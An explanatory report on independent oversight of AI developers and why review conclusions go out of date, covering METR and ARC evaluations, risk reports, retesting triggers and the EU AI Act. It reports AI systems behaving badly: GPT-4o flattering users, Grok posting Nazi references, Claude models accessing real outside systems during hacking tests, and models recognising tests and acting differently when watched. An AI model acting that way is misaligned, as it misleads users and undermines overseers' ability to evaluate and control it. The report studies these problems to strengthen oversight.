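# Independent oversight of AI developers and how it keeps up with changing systems

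## What independent oversight of AI is and what it must keep up with

Independent oversight of artificial intelligence means that people who did not build an AI system judge its safety. They may work at a nonprofit testing group, an auditing firm or a government institute, or inside the company that made the system but apart from its engineers. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a document in September 2026 that includes a voluntary pledge to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. One practical difficulty is that the system often changes while reviewers are testing it and keeps changing after they finish.

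Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, early access to several versions of the model. ARC tested, among other things, whether the model had the abilities it would need to gain power and resources on its own. Its testers could not fine-tune the model, or train it further on examples they chose, and they never had the version that OpenAI released. That version could take in longer texts and was better at solving problems, and both improvements were relevant to weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions. ARC's findings may therefore have been correct for the versions it tested but not for the one the public received. OpenAI acknowledged these limits in the model's system card, the report that a developer publishes alongside a new model, and said that ARC would have to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning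 before anyone could reliably judge the risks.

### Developers, oversight bodies, evaluations and audits

A developer is the company or group that builds and trains the AI system under review. The definition in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside review of the leading companies, includes firms that significantly extend someone else's model, for instance by training it further or connecting it to new tools. It excludes firms that only install a finished system. An oversight body is a person, organisation or committee, separate from the team building a system, with a standing task of judging that system or the developer's practices. The task must be standing because an expert who tests a model once, as a favour, has no duty to come back when the model changes.

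An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do. The tester usually gives the system questions or scenarios and analyses the responses. One evaluation might measure how well a model finds and exploits flaws in software, and another might look for lying. An audit checks a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard, using evidence that the auditor gathers or verifies. This evidence can include evaluation results. For example, an auditor might rerun the developer's hacking tests and then read the decision records to see whether managers followed the company's release rules once the results came in.

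Authors use these terms differently. Brundage and colleagues apply "evaluation" to organisations as well as models, and use "verification" for confirming a single claim, such as how much computing power a developer spent on training. They define a frontier AI audit as a combination of the two, based on deep and secure access to information that the company does not publish. They wrote that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025.

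External oversight comes from a body that the developer neither owns nor governs. The usual argument for it is that companies should not mark their own work. The blog Freedom to Tinker reported that Rumman Chowdhury, head of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, told an October 2024 workshop that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Brundage and colleagues add that a close-knit team can talk itself out of its doubts, and that commercial deadlines put pressure on safety staff to approve a release early. Outsiders may be free of those pressures but lack the access they need to see where the risks lie.

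Broad-based internal oversight comes from people within the developer's organisation but outside the development team. Not everyone would call this independent. A University of Maryland (2020) outline of the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's ideas lists internal review boards under a company's safety culture, alongside staff training and the reporting of near misses, and reserves the phrase "independent oversight" for regulators, accounting firms and insurers acting on a whole industry. This narrower usage is reasonable, since executives who set up an internal board can usually close it. But internal reviewers can hear of a planned change long before any outsider does. Whether they can act on it depends on how the company has set them up. Northeastern University's *Building Data and AI Ethics Committees* (2021) lists a clear charge, adequate resources, sufficient power and a suitable place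 in the organisation as requirements for an effective committee.

### The main kinds of body

Three kinds of organization are clearly outside the developer. Nonprofit evaluators, such as METR and SecureBio, design and run tests, sometimes on models that the public cannot yet use. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) grew out of ARC's testing team, and SecureBio measures what models can do in biology. Commercial auditors sell reviews; the consulting firm Accenture, for example, agreed in September 2026 to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Government institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models before release in cooperation with the companies.

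An outside advisory board is harder to classify because its members are experts who don't work for the company, but the developer appoints them, decides what to ask them and can normally ignore their answers. A board committee is a group of the company's own directors who oversee safety, and it has formal authority over the executives. Internal audit is a department that checks whether other departments follow the company's rules. It normally reports to the directors so that the managers it examines do not control its findings.

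Opinions differ on who should carry out most audits. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can hire and keep enough specialists, or adapt quickly enough to new kinds of model, to do most of them. They also reject a purely private system, because nobody would discipline a negligent auditor, and favour private auditors under public supervision. Many of them work for organisations that would do the auditing, so their preference warrants some caution, although the shortage of expertise in government is a real constraint.

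### Why METR did not call its early work an audit

Testing a model is easily confused with overseeing its developer, and METR published a statement to clear up this confusion about its own work. It wrote that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Anthropic's model Claude. It described the work as informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or as research collaborations, "not providing meaningful oversight".

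METR gave three reasons. It did all the work under a nondisclosure agreement, so it had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found. There was no formal expectation that the results would inform the decision to release. The testers also lacked the access they needed for a proper evaluation. For example, they did not have the final version of GPT-4 and were not allowed to fine-tune.

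By the definitions above, the GPT-4 work was a partial evaluation. The testers measured a model's abilities and did not check OpenAI's practices against a standard. METR was also not an oversight body for these companies, because it had no standing task. It wrote that it considered formal arrangements and access commitments important and did not yet have them. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Ethics and accountability in practice* describes accountability as a relationship between an actor, who must explain and justify its conduct, and a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgment, with possible consequences for the actor. METR could put questions to the model, but OpenAI did not have to justify its conduct to METR, and an unfavourable judgment from METR carried no required consequences.

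An organisation can move from one role to the other. METR later reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report, in which Anthropic had assessed the danger of its own models undermining people's work. In that review METR was examining a developer's claims about risk, which is an auditor's job. Brundage and colleagues count it among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. An audit at that level typically lasts a few weeks, and the auditor takes much of what the company reports on trust.

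Access has remained a problem in newer work. SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to test Astra, OpenAI's 2026 flagship model, before release, but that it received four. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment. NPR notes that AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of outside evaluations, lists 20 business days or more as the time an independent evaluation often needs.

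### Review before, during and after

Even a thorough test before release examines a system at only one point in time. In *The dangers of faulty, biased, or malicious algorithms requires independent oversight*, Ben Shneiderman (2016) divided independent oversight into three forms by when it happens: review of plans, continuous monitoring, and retrospective analysis of failures.

Shneiderman models the review of plans on the zoning board. In an interview for Science Friday's *Can You Hold An Algorithm Accountable?* (2017), he described how a zoning board examines the drawings of a house before anyone builds it, and an inspector later visits and issues a certificate of occupancy. For continuous monitoring, he pointed to the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which supervises banks while they operate (*Algorithmic Accountability*, lecture slides, 2017). For the analysis of failures, he used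 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes and other transport accidents and publishes its findings with recommendations. He proposed a similar National Algorithms Safety Board.

The comparison with house-building shows why AI needs more than the first form of oversight. A house with a certificate of occupancy stays roughly as the inspector saw it, and adding a storey normally requires a new application. A developer can change an AI system at any time without the reviewers hearing of it. Monitoring can catch such a change as it happens if the monitor has continuing access. Retrospective analysis comes after the harm, but it can still find dangers that nobody thought of at the planning stage. Airbags, by Shneiderman's figures, save about 2,500 lives a year, but early designs inadvertently killed about 100 children and others annually until manufacturers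 improved them. Investigators also need records. Aircraft carry flight recorders, but in 2017 Shneiderman complained that there was no standard for logging an algorithm's use.

Shneiderman also asked what powers an overseer should have. The NTSB investigates and recommends but does not regulate, and Congress gave it separate funding because it often examines the work of other government agencies. Shneiderman thought that public investigation alone would be worth having and that an investigator might also need the power to compel evidence. He left open how far its recommendations should be binding. *Independent Oversight*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, uses the same three activities to define the work of an independent review board. In his March 2023 essay *Do We Need a National Algorithms Safety Board?*, a little over six years after the original proposal, Shneiderman asked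 whether existing federal agencies, accounting firms and insurers could take on some of the work.

### Four things that change

The most obvious change is in the model itself. The developer trains it further or replaces it with a successor under the same product name. The new version may have abilities that testers found the earlier one lacked, as OpenAI thought could happen with GPT-4.

The software and tools around the model can change while the model stays the same. A developer may connect it to a web browser, let it run programs, link several copies to work together, or loosen the filter that blocks dangerous requests. Evaluators learn little about such a combination by testing the model alone. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that results have more sources of variation when evaluators test a whole system rather than just a model, and more still when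 they test several systems acting together.

A system's users and surroundings also change. People find new uses for it, criminals learn to get around its safeguards, and the developer offers it to new customers. Reviewers who judge a model safe for a few hundred vetted biologists have not shown that it is safe for the general public, even if its code stays the same.

Finally, the developer's organisation and rules change. A company may reorganise its safety team, replace the executive who signs off releases, or rewrite its safety framework, the published rules that link measured dangers to required safeguards. An auditor may have correctly found last spring that managers had followed the release rules, but that finding provides little assurance if the company has since weakened them. Brundage and colleagues recommend auditing the company as a whole because a model that the developer uses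 only internally can cause harm, and tests of its public products would not cover that model.

These changes run at different speeds. Governance may hold steady for a year, while user behaviour and software settings can shift within days.

### What keeps a review linked to the system

An oversight body can keep its review current only if it learns when the system changes, and often it does not. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments in 2025 were one-off snapshots, and that companies frequently updated their systems without giving outsiders the access they needed to reassess the risks. At the second of their four levels of assurance, auditors would at least check that the model they examined is the one in use.

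Someone then has to renew or withdraw the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to attach validity conditions to their findings. These are stated facts the conclusion depends on, such as the model version or the safeguards in force. The finding lapses when one of those facts stops being true. The GPT-4 case shows that knowing about a change is not enough. OpenAI disclosed how the final version differed and named the further tests that a reliable judgment would need, but METR had no formal arrangement that would have let it insist on them.

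The findings also have to affect decisions, and there is some evidence that they can. Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American government institutes found safety problems in testing before release and that developers then addressed them. In these cases, the developers were willing to act. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" over evaluators. He wants the law to require outside evaluation and to set how extensive it should be.

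Lastly, the body has to stay competent and independent for as long as its task lasts. It can lose competence because methods that worked on one generation of models may fail on the next. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, warned in an open statement that models are becoming so good at recognising when people are watching them that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where they believe no one is watching. Few people can keep up with these changes, and many of those who can have worked with the companies or have friends there. The access that keeps a reviewer up to date can also weaken its independence. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the developers. Accenture's evaluators at Anthropic will have access much like employees', which should help them notice changes early, but NPR reports that Accenture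 also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools.

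## How a review's conclusion goes out of date

A reviewer's conclusion applies to one version of a system in its surroundings at the time, as measured by the tests then available. It can go out of date because the developer changes the system, its surroundings change, or the tests stop measuring what they used to. A reviewer who watches only for new model releases will miss many of these changes.

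### The system changes

In April 2025 OpenAI changed the behaviour of GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, but kept the name. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The fault arose in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that in training, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the company adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy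 in check. The combined update therefore needed its own review, even after each change had been approved separately.

OpenAI did test the combined version. Its offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions run before release, generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users receive the new version and the company compares their reactions with those of other users, and the users who received it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. Despite the testers' unease, it released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

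OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took around 24 hours. If an outside body had approved GPT-4o at the start of the month, its conclusion would have applied to the wrong model for about four days and then to the right one again, while the product name stayed the same. The body might never have known about the change, because OpenAI expected it to be subtle and did not announce it.

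A developer can also change a system's behaviour without retraining the model. Elon Musk's company xAI runs the chatbot Grok, which answers posts on the social network X. In May 2025 Grok answered questions on various topics with false claims about hate crimes against white South Africans. xAI said that an employee had bypassed its code-review process to modify the chatbot, but it did not name the employee or describe the modification. Grok's own answers attributed the behaviour to its system prompt, though chatbots' explanations of how they work are unreliable.

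Two months later Grok posted Nazi references, sometimes without any user asking for them. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports xAI's explanation that a code update upstream of the bot, made at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, caused Grok to deviate from its intended behaviour. xAI removed the outdated code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt. Musk had earlier given a somewhat different explanation, that the bot was "too compliant to user prompts". Outsiders can compare the published prompt with later ones, but they can't check the rest of xAI's account this way. If the account is right, a reviewer who had tested only the underlying language model would have had little chance of predicting the failure.

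### The surroundings change

When a reviewer reports that a model cannot do something, this usually means the model failed with the methods the reviewer tried. Evaluators call the search for better methods elicitation. They might write clearer instructions, give the model a tool for running programs, or let it make many attempts and keep the best one. If somebody finds a better method after the review, the model becomes more dangerous even though it hasn't changed.

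Suppose a model finds a working attack on a certain program in 10% of its attempts. A reviewer who allows one attempt will probably see it fail. If the attempts are independent, someone who writes a script to run the same model 20 times and check each result automatically has an 88% chance of getting at least one working attack (1 − 0.9^20).

Access to a network can matter even more. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during hacking tests from the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. The same actions in a closed simulation would have harmed nobody. The models also ran without the safeguards against hacking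 that Anthropic puts on its released models, as is standard in such tests.

People disagree about how much the models' surroundings explain their behavior. Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the configuration error rather than as evidence of misaligned goals, but later backed away from that position, according to a criticism by Nathan Calvin listed in the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. If the models' goals were also at fault, repairing the network connection would not be enough to restore an earlier conclusion that the models were safe.

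The surroundings of a chatbot that searches the web include whatever other people write about it. Willison (2025) quotes an xAI statement about Grok 4, from the same month as the Nazi posts, which says that the model had no surname, so when a user asked for one, it searched the internet and picked up a viral meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler". A tester who asked the same question before the meme spread would presumably have received a harmless answer. xAI responded by changing the prompts.

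The risk can also change when people use a system differently. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI noticed that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. Flattery does more damage to someone deciding whether to leave a marriage than to someone choosing a font, so a level of sycophancy that a reviewer once thought tolerable may no longer be tolerable.

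Reviews of ordinary software go out of date in the same way when attackers get better models. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a statement by the security company Palo Alto Networks that recent models had combined several flaws, each rated low severity, into critical routes of attack. The flaws were already there, and the low ratings were reasonable while nobody could easily combine the flaws. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such attacks, so its wider claims about the danger warrant some caution.

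### The tests stop measuring what they did

METR is best known for measuring a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a human would need, that the model completes on half of its attempts. METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested in March 2026. The 95% confidence interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. According to The Decoder, the interval was so wide because only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take a human 16 hours or longer, so a success or failure on any one of them can change the estimate substantially.

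METR described results in this range as unstable and does not give precise estimates above 16 hours, though it said the suite could still distinguish a much more capable model from the current ones. If two successive models both score "at least 16 hours", a reviewer cannot tell how much more dangerous the second one is. Anthropic has run into the same problem. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's latest risk assessment, says that the company's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated. The assessment rates the risk from automated research as "low", but the post describes noticeably less conviction behind that rating than before.

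Adding longer tasks helps only for a while. In a METR note (2026) on the limitations of the time-horizon method, one of the method's main authors wrote that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper. At that pace, horizons double every three and a half months, so tasks four times as long would extend the usable range by about seven months. The same author also wrote that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and mistake a time horizon for the time an AI can work independently.

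Test results can also be too high. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that about 34% of the tasks in HCAST (64 tasks), a collection that METR's suite draws on, have public solutions, which models have very probably seen in training. It is unclear how many of those 64 were among the 97 tasks that METR used. Remembered answers inflate a model's score, whereas a shortage of hard tasks hides real improvement, and a reviewer can't separate these errors from the final score alone.

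A model may also recognise that its conduct is being tested and behave differently. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that more capable models are better at spotting inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and obstacles that look designed to provoke a certain behaviour. A test can therefore become less informative even if nobody changes it, because an environment that seemed real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

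According to OpenAI's system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. The two models had similar results on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Mowshowitz expects such evaluations to become more misleading over time, and concludes that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. His conclusion is plausible, but it depends on the assumption that models behave better when they know they are being tested.

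OpenAI compared tests with real use for models that do a lot of "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about how someone is testing or scoring them. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests made them look worse than they were. Models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use. On this evidence, a reviewer can use such a test to rank models, but should not expect the public version to misbehave at the same rate as in the test. OpenAI was studying its own models, and the result concerns one kind of behaviour.

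Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, is more pessimistic. She argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether companies have simply trained their models to do well on the published benchmarks. She thinks it is hard to say with confidence how high the risk could be, even over the next few months.

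### An illustration: how often a conclusion is current

A simple model shows how the frequency and length of reviews affect the share of time for which a conclusion is current. The rates in it are invented. Material changes, those large enough that an earlier conclusion may no longer hold, arrive at random at an average rate of r per month. Reviews start every T months, and each takes d months. The share of time for which the latest finished review still describes the system is:

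**share = e^(−rd) × (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)**

If changes to a system arrive at random at a steady average rate of *r* a month, the chance of no changes in a period of *a* months is e^(−*ra*), where e is about 2.718. With one change a month on average, the chance of a month without any is 37%, and the chance of three such months in a row is 5%.

In the model, a review describes the system as it was on the day the review began, so its conclusion is already d months old when the reviewers publish it. It remains the latest conclusion until the next review finishes T months later, when it is d + T months old. At a random moment, the latest conclusion is equally likely to be any age between d and d + T. Averaging e^(−ra) over that range gives the formula. The factor e^(−rd) is the chance that nothing changed while the reviewers were working, and the fraction accounts for the wait until the next result.

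With r = 1 and reviews that take no time, a yearly review is current 8% of the time, because the first change comes after one month on average and the conclusion is out of date for the other eleven. A quarterly review is current 32% of the time. If each quarterly review takes a month, the share falls to 12%, because the system has only a 37% chance of staying the same until the reviewers finish.

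If the reviewers instead learn of every change immediately and start a new review each time, their latest conclusion is current whenever there has been no change in the past d months. The share of time this holds is e^(−rd), which is 37% for one-month reviews and 78% for reviews that take a quarter of a month, or about a week.

| When reviews start | Review takes no time | Review takes a quarter of a month | Review takes one month |
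|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | 8% | 6% | 3% |
| Every quarter | 32% | 25% | 12% |
| Every month | 63% | 49% | 23% |
| After every change | 100% | 78% | 37% |

*Share of time with a current conclusion, at an average of one material change a month.*

Faster reviews hardly help a body that reviews once a year. Even an instant review would raise the share of time its conclusion is up to date only from 3% to 8%. For a body that responds to every change, only the length of the review matters. Even if its reviews take a month, its conclusions are up to date more of the time than those of a body that reviews quarterly and finishes instantly.

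### Where the assumptions fail

One material change a month is a round-number assumption, and the true rate depends on which changes count as material. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in just under a year, or about 0.4 a month. At that rate, quarterly reviews lasting a month would be current 39% of the time, compared with 12% at one change a month. That count excludes changes to other parts of the product, such as its tools and filters.

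The rate may not stay steady either. In November 2026 METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (range about 1.3 to 3 times), as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If the rate of material changes also doubled, to two a month, the 12% would fall to 2%. But faster progress could instead mean larger changes at the same frequency.

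Changes also tend to come in bursts. OpenAI made three to GPT-4o within a week: the update, the new system prompt and the rollback. Reviews stay current for more of the time when changes are bunched, because several changes close together invalidate only one conclusion and leave longer quiet periods between bursts. If the same twelve changes a year came in three random bursts of four, an instant quarterly review would be current about 70% of the time rather than 32%. The formula also leaves out rollbacks, which can make an old conclusion valid again.

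The most doubtful assumption is that reviewers detect every change. If they detect only half the changes, the share for reviews that follow each change also halves, to 18% for month-long reviews. (In general it becomes p × e^(−rd), where p is the proportion they detect.) Developers can also miss changes. According to the blog post on Anthropic's August report, the company had disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier, in a classifier (a type of automatic filter) relevant to chemical and biological risks. Anyone whose conclusion depended on that filter would have had no reason to begin a new review.

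The material under review may change before reviewers finish. METR (2026) was reviewing the 11 February version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 when the company sent it a revised version on 3 March. METR wrote a second review to cover the changes and published both reviews on 12 March.

Most importantly, a current conclusion can still be wrong. The formula counts every new review as a success, including one that uses saturated tests or tests that the model recognises as tests. Its results are therefore upper limits on the share of time during which the conclusion is both current and correct.

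### METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

On 20 October 2026, METR published a review of one section of a Risk Report that Anthropic had released on 14 August. The section covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend where the consequences could be catastrophic. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its argument in eight main claims, including that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely. The argument focuses on two models, Mythos 5 and an internal one called "Model 2", which Anthropic considered slightly more capable overall. It covers models as they stood on 15 July.

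Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as relatively lightweight and say that they worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. The reviewers made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments and kept all their conclusions. In Mowshowitz's summary, METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

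The review came out 67 days after the report and 97 days after the date that the report describes. The formula uses the 97-day interval because it runs from the date of the system described to the date when the public could read an outside opinion of it. At an average of one material change a month, the chance of no change in 97 days would be about 4%. The reviewers' work may have taken much less time, and Anthropic saw the review before the public did.

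Anthropic released at least two notable models in those 97 days, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5. METR had tested Opus 5.5 before its release and published a summary on 22 September, four weeks before the review of the older models appeared. On 9 September Anthropic disclosed the fourth hacking incident. It had happened in January, but Anthropic's first search missed it, and staff found it in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. The discovery added new evidence about the model's behaviour, even though the model itself had not changed.

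A new release does not by itself show that the August conclusion was wrong. Part of Anthropic's argument is that experience with its earlier models makes hidden misalignment unlikely in the new ones. If that reasoning is sound, it should also give some support to the same conclusion about the next generation. But the report lists among its limitations that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

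Anthropic had tried before to make a conclusion last longer. In its pilot sabotage report of summer 2025, which METR (2025) reviewed, it argued that its finding of very low risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would also apply to future models within a stated scope. A new release would make the finding out of date only if it fell outside that scope. This is sensible if the scope depends on facts that someone can check, but it leaves more room for argument about whether a particular model still fits.

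A conclusion can instead be limited to models up to a certain capability, but the developer may have a more capable model before the review appears. Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that the risk from automated research was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable model. METR (2026) published its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* on 8 May, having already tested the more capable Mythos Preview in March. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had had models of that class since February. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, but even a favourable verdict would not have covered Anthropic's strongest model.

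METR reviewed the corresponding section of the August report with much better access, including a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the 15 July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, so the public learned of this possible early warning 113 days after the coverage date. After reading the findings, Cotra went further and wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research seemed to have been crossed already. Anthropic had also revised its threshold for automated research since the February report, so a finding about the threshold in one report does not apply directly to the other.

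## Which changes should reopen a review

A change is material if it puts an earlier conclusion in doubt, so materiality depends on the conclusion as well as the change. Suppose a reviewer found that a chatbot could not help a novice make a pathogen. Adding a search tool might put that finding in doubt, but speeding up the chatbot's responses would not. The same search tool would hardly affect an audit of whether managers signed off releases properly.

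A trigger is a rule that requires a new review after a specified event or measurement. The people who write triggers can't foresee every conclusion that someone will later rely on, so they have to choose something observable and accept that the trigger will sometimes miss a material change or fire for a trivial one.

### Four kinds of trigger

Some triggers reopen a review when a developer has used a certain multiple of the computing power behind an earlier model, or when a test score has risen by a certain amount. The developer knows these numbers during training, so the review can reopen before release. But computing power is a poor measure of dangers that come from new tools or better instructions.

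A time trigger reopens a review after a fixed period, whatever has happened. Nobody has to notice a change first, so it is a useful backstop against gradual improvements that no one is measuring. Because the period is fixed, the review may come far too late for a system that changes every month, and it is wasted on a system that hasn't changed.

Triggers can also be tied to changes in use or safeguards, such as when the developer opens a model to new customers, connects it to a tool or loosens a filter. A review's conclusions often depend on these conditions, but the developer is usually the one who judges whether a change is significant. A safeguard can also fail without anyone deciding to change it, as when an Anthropic classifier had an eleven-month gap that the company did not notice at the time.

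An incident trigger reopens a review after harm or a near miss. By then there is less room to argue about whether the danger is real, but the review comes late, and it can't start until somebody discovers the incident. Anthropic's fourth hacking incident went undiscovered for about seven months.

The UK government's testing body lists three occasions for testing in the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which it wrote before taking its present name in February 2025:

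- A model exceeds the previous state of the art on general benchmarks, during training or after release.
- The developer significantly changes a released system, for example by linking it to web search, fine-tuning it for a specialist field, letting it take in longer texts or allowing customers to fine-tune it.
- Outsiders make an advance that affects what the system can do, such as a new framework for running AI agents or a new way around safeguards.

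The last item would reopen a review even if the developer had changed nothing. The list has no time limit or incident trigger. The institute presented it as a more sophisticated approach than its practice at the time, which was to test models before and after release.

Comparing each model with the state of the art misses a developer that always stays slightly behind the leader, even if its newest model is as dangerous as the leading model of a year earlier. Testers would need one of the other two occasions, or a fixed threshold of danger, to identify such a model.

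### Anthropic's retesting rules, 2023 to 2026

Under the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic would test models for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even if a model reached that point partway through training. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods. Anthropic would also test every three months to account for fine-tuning and better tools.

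The October 2024 revision kept both triggers but made them conditions for a full assessment. Anthropic would first run a quicker check of whether a model was notably more capable than the last one fully assessed. A model counted as notably more capable if it had a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Anthropic counted those improvements in calendar time because it had no better measure. It had doubled the interval from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed testing.

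Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in February 2026. It dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and it relies on Risk Reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. A report can cover several models and the company's safeguards together, which helps in assessing risks that no single model creates. But this schedule is slow for a company that can release two notable models in about three months.

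A developer can also rewrite a trigger before its conditions are met. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (May 2025) describes such a case. Anthropic's 2023 policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and the company promised to define the fourth level by the time it reached the third. When it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level's safeguards in May 2025, its policy gave general capability thresholds for the fourth level but not the detailed "warning sign evaluations" it had promised. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 version was outdated, pointed to the October 2024 revision and said the company had a defined process for changing the policy, including board approval.

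Revising a policy in light of experience is reasonable, and Anthropic published a marked-up comparison of the two versions. But the main version history did not flag the change, so an outsider who had relied on the original promise would have had to find it in the comparison. A change to a trigger should count as a material change for any review that assumed the old trigger.

### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

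The EU's AI Act places its strictest requirements on high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or forms part of a medical device. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment showing that it meets those requirements. For many of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, providers do this assessment themselves.

Article 3(23), as given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a substantial modification as a change after a system goes on the market or into service that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modify the purpose for which the provider had assessed the system.

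myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4* requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification to the system, even if the modified system stays with its current user. If a system continues to learn after release, changes to it do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

The explanatory text calls for reassessment in more cases than the definition does. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, a system should count as new whenever a change, such as a new operating system or software architecture, "may affect" its compliance. The definition covers only changes that actually affect compliance. A provider following the recital would reopen the assessment before knowing a change's effect, whereas one following the definition could test the change first and reopen it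 only if there was a problem. Recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law but do not override its articles.

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, applies the definition to a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants to entry-level shop jobs. Staff then start using it to choose employees for promotion, feed it attendance records and performance reviews, and add a feature that analyses video. He considers this likely to be a substantial modification if the first assessment did not anticipate it. He finds other changes harder to classify, such as retraining on the latest twelve months of applications, replacement of the underlying language model by the vendor, or lowering the shortlist cut-off through an ordinary settings menu. Lowering the cut-off can change who gets an interview without altering any code or training data.

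In these cases, whether a change reopens the review depends largely on what the provider wrote in the first assessment. Schnurr points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define its scope. A provider that foresees a wide range of changes can make them later without a new assessment, so reviewers should ask for evidence that the system would be safe across the whole range. A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes its provider under the Act and must have it assessed.

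Schnurr's hospital example shows a gap that one provider could not close by careful drafting. One system scores patients' risk before surgery. Another monitors them on the ward afterwards, with stricter alarm limits for patients whom the first system rated high-risk. The first vendor recalibrates its model on newer patients, within a plan that it declared in advance, and the model becomes more accurate for elderly patients. But the scores no longer mean what they meant when the ward system's makers validated it, so that system may miss patients who are getting worse. Neither system has undergone a substantial modification on its own, but the combination has become less safe.

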